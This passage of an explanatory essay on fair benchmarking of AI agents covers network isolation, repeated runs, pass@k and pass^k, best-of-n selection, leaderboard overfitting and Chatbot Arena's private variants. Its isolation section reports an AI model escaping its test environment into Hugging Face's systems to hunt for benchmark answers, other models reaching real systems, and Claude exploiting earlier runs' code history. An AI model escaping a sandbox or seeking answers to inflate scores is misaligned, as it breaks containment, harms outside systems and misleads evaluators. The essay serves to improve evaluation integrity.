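An organiser can write rules that apply to the contestant as well as its handler. The AI Cyber Challenge needed such a rule because its organisers had taken real software and inserted most of the flaws themselves. A system with a copy of the original could have found those flaws by comparing the two versions. DARPA forbade both this and guessing which lines the organisers had written. Teams had to hand over their code, so the organisers could check it for these methods.

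That works less well when a model chooses its own methods during the run, since the builder may never have written the forbidden step. Blocking access to the answers is safer than telling the agent in a prompt not to look them up, because the agent may not obey and someone would then have to read the record of the run to find out.

### What isolation secures and what it costs

Isolation means that the agent's computer has no outside network connection, or can reach only a few addresses that the organiser has approved. It stops the agent from looking up solutions online, blocks secret messages to or from the builder, and keeps the agent from leaking private tasks. It also protects real websites from the agent's mistakes. It doesn't remove answers that are in the agent's own files or that the model learned in training.

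Organisers have to check that the isolation works. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, to look for a benchmark's solutions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recounts that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had reached real systems. According to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the incidents.

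Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a few spot checks would probably have missed them. An organiser can instead have a program try to reach an outside address before every run, and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that works during the run. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries hard to escape, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

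Even when isolation works, it makes some tasks impossible. An offline agent can repair a bug or play a game, but it can't browse the web to answer BrowseComp's questions, compare today's prices or book a flight on a real website. Complete isolation also excludes hosted models, which is why the AI Cyber Challenge let its systems connect to approved ones.

There are several arrangements between a sealed room and the open web.

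| Connection | What the agent can reach | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Files on the test machine | Search the web or use a hosted model |
| Approved addresses only | Chosen models and software | Search the open web |
| Stored copy of part of the web | Pages saved before the test | Find current information or use real accounts |
| Live web with some pages blocked | Nearly everything else | Very little, but new leaks can appear |

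For software repairs, limiting agents to a list of approved addresses is usually enough, though the list takes some work. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company, which trains coding models, tried to stop its agents from finding repairs on GitHub. Blocking that one site was harder than the company expected. An organiser can avoid some of this trouble by downloading the necessary software in advance and keeping it on a local server.

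For research tasks, a stored copy of the web is a reasonable compromise. The organiser can search it for leaked answers before the test, every agent sees the same pages, and no agent can leave traces for the next one. But the copy will lack pages that an agent might find by a route nobody predicted, so an unusual but good search may fail.

Under any of these arrangements, a hosted model could still search the web without the organiser knowing, because it runs on the company's computers.

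## Running the same agent many times

Under British Micromouse rules, a mouse gets up to five runs and only the fastest counts. A builder who runs an agent five times and reports the best score is applying much the same rule. But a mouse makes its few runs in public. An agent's builder can run a hundred copies at once and publish one result, and outsiders may never learn that the others were run.

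People rerun agents many times when the tasks are public. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that users have submitted nearly a million scorecards on the benchmark's public games.

A mouse's best run also means something different from an agent's. At APEC in 2026, PIGGY-ONE took 66.6 seconds on its first run, 17.4 on its second and 8.7 on its third. The later runs were faster because it had a map by then. An agent normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so its tenth run is no better on average than its first, and the best of the ten is mostly a result of luck.

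### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task on each run, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Two measures describe what happens over *k* runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The first is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and the second is the chance that they all do. For five runs, they come out very differently:

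| Chance of success on one run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 33% |

Pass@k measures how often an agent solves a task at least once in *k* tries. This is useful when someone can easily tell which try worked, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Pass^k measures how often the agent succeeds on all *k* tries. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it because a shop's agent should handle the same request correctly for every customer. GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on one try but only 25% on all eight tries, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

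For software repairs, pass@k can overstate how useful an agent is. The benchmark's hidden tests identify the repair that works, but a programmer with five proposed repairs doesn't have those tests and may have to review all five.

A pass@k score also doesn't show how often a single run succeeds. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does. If the attempts were independent and Astra was equally likely to solve every task, a success rate of 70% per attempt would be enough, since 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99.2%. If it always solved 99.2% of the tasks and never solved the rest, the rate per attempt would be 99.2%, and any rate in between is also consistent with the score.

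#### Why the average isn't enough

The formulas apply to one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average score into them can give badly wrong answers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models, each with two harnesses and two randomness settings. Each of the twelve combinations ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs.

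One of their agents, the model DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and extra tries made little difference on either kind.

According to Anthropic's guide to agent tests, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by ten tries. That is about right for a task with a 50% chance of success on each try, but a benchmark that mixes very easy and impossible tasks will stay well short of both limits.

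Bjarnason and colleagues estimated pass@5 by considering every way to choose five of the ten runs. If an agent solved a task in three of the ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible choices contain no success, so the estimate for that task is 231 ÷ 252 ≈ 92%. Putting *p* = 0.3 into the formula gives 83%, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average when *p* is estimated from so few runs.

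Even with three runs, an agent can solve far more problems at least once than it solves every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code harness on operations-research problems. Of the 34 hard problems, the agent solved 11 at least once in three runs, but only one all three times.

### The best of ten runs

Selecting the best run raises the score of a whole benchmark too, though by less. Take a benchmark of 500 tasks and an agent that solves each with a chance of 0.7. Its score on one run has a standard deviation of

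√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2 percentage points. For scores that roughly follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Here that is about 3 points, so a builder who reports the best of ten runs can expect to publish about 73% for an agent whose true rate is 70%. With a hundred runs the gain would be about 5 points.

Three points are enough to reverse a ranking. If a rival's agent has a true rate of 72% and the rival runs it once and reports the score, the 70% agent's best score from ten runs will be higher roughly two times in three.

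In Micromouse everyone is scored on their best run, so everyone can benefit from making several runs. The same would be true for agents if each got ten runs and the best counted, although erratic agents would gain more than steady ones. Comparisons are unfair mainly when the scores are selected from different numbers of runs, especially if readers don't know those numbers.

#### When tasks differ in difficulty

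The 2-point figure assumes that every task is equally hard, which gives the largest variation between runs for a given average score. A task with success chance *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of tasks solved. A task the agent solves half the time adds 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten adds 0.09, and one it always or never solves adds nothing.

Suppose instead that the agent always solves 300 of the 500 tasks, never solves another 100, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. It still solves 70% on average. The variance is now 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point. The best of ten runs is only about 1.5 points above the agent's average.

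The same ten runs of this agent could support four quite different headlines:

| What the builder reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten runs | 70% |
| Best of the ten runs | About 71.5% |
| Tasks solved at least once | About 80% |
| Tasks solved every time | About 60% |

All four are true if the builder labels them properly. The 80% would be very misleading next to a rival's score from one run.

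A score can still be imprecise when reruns differ little, because it also depends on the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of variation. In the example, the total variance per task is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which reruns account for 0.05 and differences between tasks for 0.16. If the organiser drew 500 new tasks of the same kind, the score would vary by about 2 points. Averaging endless reruns on the old tasks would only reduce that to about 1.8 points.

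The figure to use depends on the claim. Ten reruns can show how well an agent does on these 500 repairs, but results for software repairs in general also depend on luck in the choice of tasks, which must be allowed for.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of that luck, because similar agents tend to find the same tasks hard. Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from reruns, so averaging several runs helps a lot. In one SWE-bench Verified comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the tasks contributed only about a sixth as much noise as the reruns.

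### How much real agents vary

The measured spreads are consistent with this. In the twelve combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym harness, for example, averaged 23.9%, with a worst run of 21.4% and a best of 26.4%. The standard deviation was 1.4 points; it would have been 1.9 if all the tasks were equally hard. By the best-of-ten rule, a standard deviation of 1.4 should put the best run 2.2 points above the average, and it was actually 2.5 points above.

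These were open-weight models, and none averaged much above 64%. If an agent solves 90% of the 500 tasks and its results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its score can't be above about 1.3 points, so the strongest current agents probably vary less on this benchmark than these did.

#### A different word at token 94

The randomness comes partly from temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model picks among likely next words. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the likeliest word, so every run should be the same. But small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, which depend on the hardware and the server's other requests, can change which word ranks as likeliest. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature 0 as at the usual settings.

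In one of their examples, the agent had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for the class, and the other planned to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the task.

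Turning the temperature down can also make an agent worse. With the simpler of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. An organiser who required every agent to run at temperature 0 would make results only slightly more repeatable and could penalise some models heavily.

#### Where the variation sits

*AgentLens* (2026) ran an agent five times and got an average of 67.28 on a 100-point index, with a standard deviation of 0.94. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time and was inconsistent on the other 16. *AgentLens* calls the unstable points a small set, though they are half the total. The index stayed fairly steady because lucky and unlucky results partly cancelled out.

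Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time. On an expenses task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, so the ranking of the two models reversed between the first run and the third.

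#### Differences between machines

Some variation comes from the computers the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with one Claude model and one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. With the strictest memory and processor limits, 5.8% of the tasks failed because of faults in the test system. Without limits, 0.5% did, and the agent's score was 6 points higher. Part of the gain came because the agent could install large packages and run heavy programs. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

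Ten runs on one machine on one afternoon would miss this kind of variation, because they share the same conditions. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers slow down when busy, but hasn't measured the effect. It recommends spreading runs over several days and being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the two setups match.

#### How many runs to make

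Organisers need more runs to detect smaller differences, and halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. This assumes the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A single run of each agent is normally enough to detect a 10-point improvement.

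### Charging for attempts

Instead of limiting attempts, an organiser can make them cost something. ARC-AGI-3 does this for moves within a game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current formula for a level that the agent completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The official test stops the agent after 50 actions, so 4% is the lowest score for an agent that finishes.

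The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by people who completed it the first time they played the game. When an even number of people finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so an agent that fails only the last level can score at most 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 67%.

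A cap limits the reward for beating the human baseline, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate a game's score. The methodology page and the text of *ARC-AGI-3* both give a maximum of 1.15 per level, but the equation in that paper caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 1.15² ≈ 1.32. This discrepancy only affects how far a fast level can make up for a slow one, because another cap prevents the whole game from scoring above 100%.

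The formula has also changed. According to an update notice from ARC Prize, the baseline used to be the second-best human, and the level cap used to be 1.0. Suppose the second-best person needed 8 actions and the median person needed 10. An agent that took 10 would score (8 ÷ 10)² = 64% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one. Anyone comparing scores needs to know which formula produced them.

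#### Two ways to charge for exploring

APEC's charge for maze time rises steadily: each extra minute of searching costs 2 seconds, however long the search has already taken.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent loses the most points for its first wasted moves. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 loses 75 points on that level. It loses another 14 by going from 40 to 60, and only about 5 more by going from 60 to 80. An agent that explores twice as much as a person therefore scores far lower, but one that is already doing badly has little to lose by trying things at random until it reaches the limit of five times the human baseline.

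A mouse can also search slowly and still win, because APEC counts only a fraction of its search time but all of its final run. ARC-AGI-3 counts exploring moves and winning moves equally. *ARC-AGI-3* says the score follows a measure from robot navigation that combines whether the robot reaches the goal with the length of its path.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can reason at length or use a tool without lowering its score, as long as it doesn't make a move, whereas the clock at APEC runs while the mouse's processor works. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program called `maze_solver.py` for a maze-like game and later added others to deal with fights and moving guards, according to ARC Prize. An agent with such a program could try a thousand routes in its own simulation and be scored only on the one it used in the game. That seems fair if the aim is to measure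 how much experience of the game an agent needs. The score is little guide to the cost of computing, which ARC Prize reports separately.

Neither penalty applies to repeats of the whole test. If a builder plays a public game a hundred times and publishes only the most efficient attempt, the other ninety-nine don't lower the builder's score.

### ARC Prize's single run

ARC Prize bases each official score on a single run. This prevents the best-of-ten problem if the first complete run always counts. It also saves a lot of money, since nine runs of GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness at maximum effort would have cost about $235,000.

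The drawback is that nobody can see how much the score would have varied. With the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored lower at low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with reasoning effort set to none (35.2%) or medium (38.6%).

The 17.7-point dip from no reasoning effort to low could be bad luck, but that doesn't seem likely. Even if each game's score had a standard deviation of 40 points from run to run, the difference between two averages over the semi-private set's 55 games would have a standard deviation of only 40 × √(2 ÷ 55) ≈ 7.6 points. Perhaps Astra wrote more of its thinking into its visible notes when it had no private reasoning, and the harness kept those notes. This would fit with the run with no reasoning effort being the most expensive of the six. A second run at both levels would show whether the dip was real.

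The same arithmetic suggests that one run per model is enough when the gap is large, such as the 31 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon with the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, the two models are only 0.2 points apart, too close to tell which is better from one run each.

The policy doesn't remove selection completely, either. Astra's 99.9% was the best of six Provider Adapter runs at different levels of reasoning effort, so choosing it partly meant choosing among versions of the agent.

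The handling of failed runs can also bias results. ARC Prize may leave out a reasoning level if the connection to the model keeps failing, and it promises to disclose and explain any omission. An organiser deciding whether to repeat a run after a technical fault should check the error log without looking at the score. Otherwise, the organiser will tend to repeat only low-scoring runs.

#### Declaring the runs in advance

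As a compromise between one run and unlimited runs, the organiser could announce a fixed number before the test, such as three per agent, and use the average as the official score. Averaging three runs reduces the rerun noise by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7, and the three scores give at least a rough idea of the spread. If three full runs are too expensive for the largest models, the organiser could repeat only a random sample of the tasks.

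The announcement has to come first because builders may be tempted to make one more run. The agent with a true rate of 70% and a 2-point standard deviation has about a 7% chance of reaching 73% on a given run, but about an even chance of reaching it at least once in ten runs. A builder who is prepared to make ten runs but stops at the first 73% might report only three or four, even though being willing to continue raised the chance of getting that score.

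If the tasks are private, the organiser can enforce the budget by running every agent itself. If the tasks are public but the answers are private, the organiser can at least count how many times each builder asks for a score. On SWE-bench, builders can grade their agents themselves, so the organiser has to take a declared budget on trust.

### What a report should state

A benchmark report should give readers enough information to work out what kind of score they are looking at:

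- **The number of runs.** This includes abandoned runs and crashes, with the reason for each. It should also say whether the builder or the organiser fixed the number beforehand.
- **All the results.** The best format is a table with one row per task and one column per run. From that, anyone can calculate the average, the spread, pass@k and pass^k.
- **The selection rule.** "Average of five runs", "best of five runs" and "solved at least once in five runs" are all acceptable, but a bare percentage isn't.
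- **Memory.** The report should state what the agent could remember during a run and whether anything carried over to the next one.

Information can carry over between runs by accident. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the code history left by earlier attempts at the same task. The later runs were therefore not independent, so the formulas for pass@k and pass^k didn't apply.

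Learning from one run to the next can be part of the test, as it is for a mouse. The benchmark report should then list the results in order, because the test is meant to show improvement between runs. APEC's 2026 results list every completed run in order, with its maze time and any penalty, but leave out failed runs. The entry for FrankenMouse goes from run 1 to run 3, so readers can't tell what happened in run 2.

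## Testing many versions on the same tasks

A Micromouse club could use the same maze every month without ever letting builders see it. The maze would stay covered between contests, officials would collect the mice before uncovering it, and builders would wait outside. The club would announce only each mouse's best time. Even with everyone following the rules, a builder who made the turns gentler in March and got a worse time could undo the change in April. By December, after months of such adjustments, the mouse would be suited to that particular maze.

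The same thing can happen on an agent benchmark with hidden tasks. A team submits an agent, sees its score, changes the prompt and submits again. The team obeys the code lock every time but still learns something about the tasks from the score. On 100 tasks a score has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. That is little information, but each submission can add more. The team also builds each new version on the lucky results of earlier ones, whereas someone who reports the best of ten identical runs benefits from luck only once.

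### Learning the answers from the scores

A contestant who knows nothing about the subject could answer a test of 100 hidden yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each one. The contestant could then change one answer at a time and watch the score.

| Submission | Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All answers by coin toss | 48 | Keep |
| 2 | Question 1 from yes to no | 49 | Keep |
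| 3 | Question 2 from no to yes | 48 | Undo |
| 4 | Question 3 from yes to no | 50 | Keep |

The contestant scores 100% after at most 101 submissions. On 100 new questions, the same contestant would have to toss coins again and would get about 50 right.

Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack in *The Ladder* that needs no control over single answers. They simulated a contest with 12,000 yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker, who doesn't need to know which labels count, submits lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least half, and combines them by majority vote on each label. A kept list is right on about 50.6% of the 4,000 labels on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists, the combined list should get about 61% of the 4,000 labels right, while staying at 50% on the other 8,000.

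Real contestants do milder versions of this. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, one team led the public leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking, which used separate data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score.

### How fast the error grows

In statistics, a holdout is a set of data kept aside for checking. A program's score on the holdout is a fair estimate of how well it does on new data if the program doesn't depend on the holdout. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the program becomes dependent as soon as a team changes it because of an earlier holdout score.

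To see how much this matters, start with a builder who fixes *k* versions in advance and scores them all on *n* tasks. The chance that any of the scores is off by more than ε is at most

2*k* × e^(−2ε²*n*)

With 500 tasks and a 5% chance of failure, this limits the error to about 6 points for one version, 9 points for 100 versions and 11 points for 10,000. The limit grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *k*.

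Now suppose the builder chooses each version after seeing the previous score. Even if the builder only notices whether the score went up or down, there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on. The formula has to cover all of the roughly 2ᵏ versions the builder might have ended up with. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to *k*, so the possible error now grows as √(*k* ÷ *n*), and a hundred times as many submissions can mean ten times the error. The random-guess attack shows that errors can actually grow this fast.

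*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the danger in ordinary data analysis with an experiment. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no program could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst selected 500 measurements that seemed to predict the labels and checked each one on the holdout. The finished program then scored more than 63% on the same holdout.

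Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls what the analyst learns from the holdout. On an agent benchmark, it would compare an agent's score on the public tasks with its score on the hidden ones. If the two were close, say within 4 points, it would report only the public score, which the builder already knows. Otherwise it would report the hidden score with random noise added. A builder whose agent does equally well on both sets therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden tasks.

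Dwork and colleagues proved that Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that fail the comparison grows no faster than the square of that size. But it needs public and hidden tasks of the same kind and difficulty. ARC-AGI-3's public and hidden tasks differ, so nearly every agent would fail the comparison.

### Releasing only clear improvements

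The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, is simpler and needs no public tasks for comparison. The organiser chooses a margin, such as 2 points. If a new version beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't tell whether the new version is slightly better or much worse.

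With a 2-point margin, a team can see at most about 50 improvements between 0% and 100%, however often it submits. A thousand ordinary scores on 500 tasks could carry almost 9,000 bits of information, compared with at most about 920 for the Ladder's replies by Blum and Hardt's count.

They prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log *k* ÷ *n*)^(1/3), apart from a constant, and that no method can do better than √(log *k* ÷ *n*). The first formula gives about 24 points for 1,000 submissions on 500 tasks, so the guarantee is of little use on a benchmark that small. In practice the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Under the random-guess attack, the score it gave the attacker stayed close to the true score. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

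The Ladder becomes less reliable as the test gets smaller. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in it that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the number of items on which two submissions differ. If an old and a new agent get different results on 60 of 500 tasks, the new one has to solve at least 8 more tasks overall before its score appears. That would stop builders from chasing gains of one or two tasks. But an agent's score also varies between runs, so a builder could resubmit the same version until a lucky run clears the margin. The organiser would have to count reruns as submissions.

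### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about repeated testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many model variants on the Arena under code names and published only one score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision. They identified the owners by asking the models who had made them, which usually works but can produce mistakes. The conference abstract adds that one provider tested 27 variants and then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

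"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulates a company that tests 20 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best, which raises its score by about 50 points. The paper also reports a test on the real site, where two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

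LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected margin of error. It also objected that Singh and colleagues chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

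The two estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Under the assumptions in the appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, voting noise has a standard deviation of 6.34 points after 3,000 votes. If 50 variants are equally good, the luckiest should score about 14 points too high. (The appendix gives 17.7, but its formula overstates the effect for 50 variants.) If the variants also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer of the 50 should land about 47 points above the average. Of those, about 43 come from the variant being better on the Arena, and only 4 are luck, which more votes would remove.

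LMArena considers those 43 points a benefit, because the company testing the models has found its best one and can release it. I think that is fair for the released model. But a company with 50 tries has an advantage over a company with one, even if both are equally good at building models. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply skipped this point. Readers who see only the winning score can't adjust for the number of tries.

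A model that does better on the Arena may not be better in general. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. With 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and doesn't represent the real site. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can get much better at one test's style of question without gaining general knowledge.

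Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena announced plans to state explicitly that every company may test several variants before a release, and to mark which models it has retired. If a company has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes.

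### Why Kaggle contests show so little of it

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests and found little sign that repeated testing had inflated scores. Kaggle scores each submission on two parts of the test set. Teams see the public score at once, but the private score stays hidden until the contest ends. Teams can tune only to the public part, so a program that does much better there than on the private part has probably adapted to it.

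In most contests the public and private scores agreed closely, and when the best submissions did overfit, it typically lowered their accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions usually had a very small test set or different kinds of data in the public and private parts. In a contest on decoding brain signals, for example, the organisers had split the data by person. A more recent study, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

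Blum and Hardt offer an explanation. If teams pay attention only when a new version clearly beats their old one, they are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Hardt helped show how bad the problem could get, and he also co-wrote the Kaggle study, which found that it rarely gets that bad.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude from their results that limits on reusing a test set are questionable. I doubt this follows, because Kaggle already restricts how often teams may submit, so the contests show what happens with limits in place. Kaggle teams also know that the private scores will decide the prizes, so they gain nothing by fitting the public part. On a benchmark with no final test, teams are judged on the public score, so they can gain by fitting the public tasks.

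### Benchmarks with few tasks

Agent benchmarks also have far fewer tasks than most of these contests, whose public test sets often had thousands of items. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private games, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports that the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 133 entries, based on 59 different approaches, by September 2025. The tasks are public, so nobody knows how many unpublished versions the builders also tried, and they could read every failed repair as well as the score.

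Agent benchmarks are harder to exploit for two reasons. First, a coin toss gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, but random text almost never repairs a bug, so the random-guess attack fails. Second, a full run of an expensive agent can cost thousands of dollars, which limits how many versions a builder can test. A subtler danger remains, which is that a builder will keep the prompts and settings that happen to suit a few hundred particular tasks.

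A small test set doesn't always lead to overfitting. Among the contests scored by accuracy in the Kaggle study, the one with the most submissions had 35,247 on only 696 public items, and Roelofs and colleagues present it as typical. Two of their exceptions had 400 and 209 public items. Some of the gap between public and private scores in those two may have been chance, because scores on so few items are imprecise.

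ARC Prize's contest is probably the closest agent benchmarks come to the Kaggle data. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries over about seven months, or about 10 per team, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The running leaderboard used 120 semi-private tasks, and a separate set of 120 private tasks decided the prizes. That average is low, but some teams surely submitted far more, and teams that share code also share what they have learned from their scores.

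With so few tasks, nobody could detect overfitting of the size that Roelofs and colleagues found. For an agent that solves 24% of the tasks, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 120 has a standard error of about

√(2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. A 1-point effect would disappear in that. Fourth and fifth place in 2025 were only 0.14 points apart, which is less than one task.

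Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the running and final leaderboards for 2026. ARC Prize reported that one mid-season prizewinner in the ARC-AGI-3 contest found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard. That could simply be because the leaderboard used different games.

The Kaggle results are reassuring about contests with thousands of test items, submission limits and a separate final test. Designers of agent benchmarks can adopt the limits and the final test, which matter more there because agent benchmarks have fewer tasks.

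### Limiting what builders can learn

The most direct remedy is to limit submissions. In a companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues show that an analyst who has received *b* bits about a holdout could have ended up with at most 2ᵇ different programs. Putting that number into the earlier formula gives a ceiling on the error for a 500-task benchmark, again with a 5% chance of failure:

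| Scores the builder has seen | Most bits they can carry | Ceiling on the error of the next score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 points |
| 3 | 27 | 15 points |
| 10 | 90 | 26 points |

Ordinary builders will stay far below these ceilings, which allow for a builder who extracts every possible bit from the scores. Still, the table shows that even ten scores are too many for a firm guarantee on 500 tasks. Rounding scores to the nearest 5 points would lower the last ceiling to about 18, but would also hide small real improvements.

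A final set of tasks that the organiser uses only once gives much better protection. Builders can tune to the running leaderboard as much as the limits allow, because those scores don't decide the final result. Before the final test, each builder names one entry, and the organiser scores only that one. If the organiser scored every entry and took each builder's best, builders with more entries would have more chances to get a high score by luck. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests agents on old Kaggle contests, grades them against the private leaderboards because some Kaggle submissions had overfitted the public ones.

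Setting aside a final set leaves fewer tasks for each score. If an organiser with 500 tasks keeps 200 for the final, the standard error of a 70% score rises from about 2.0 points on all 500 to 3.2 on the final set. The organiser also needs a new final set for the next round, but can use the old one for the running leaderboard. If ARC Prize kept the same 120 private tasks for 2025 and 2026, teams in the second year could start from the published agents that had done best on them. That would reveal a little about the tasks, but far too little to explain a rise from 24% to 91%.

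Submission limits fail if a builder can enter under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company with ten accounts could require ten times as many tasks. APEC prevents something similar by giving each chassis one allocation. But a builder can rename an agent in seconds, so a benchmark should give the allocation to the developer rather than the agent.

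Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena cap the number of variants each company can test at a time, for example at three. The cap would be per company because an organiser can't check whether two hosted models are really different. They also recommend publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants. A company could still try several versions, but everyone would see how many it had tried and how each one had scored.

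If the harness and the model come from different developers, a sensible rule would be to count the attempt against everyone who receives the score and can change the agent in response. If a small company tests its harness with a hosted model and keeps the result to itself until the final, only that company uses up an attempt. If it sends the score to the model's maker, the maker should lose one too. Otherwise, a model company could get around its own limit by having ten harness builders submit on its behalf.

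## Contamination through training data

Submission limits control how much builders can learn from a benchmark's scores, but they don't affect what a model has already memorized. A company could enter an agent only once, lock every part of it and cut it off from the internet, and the agent could still score 100% by reproducing memorized answers. This is called contamination through training data, the huge collection of text and code used to set a model's weights.

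### The order of events

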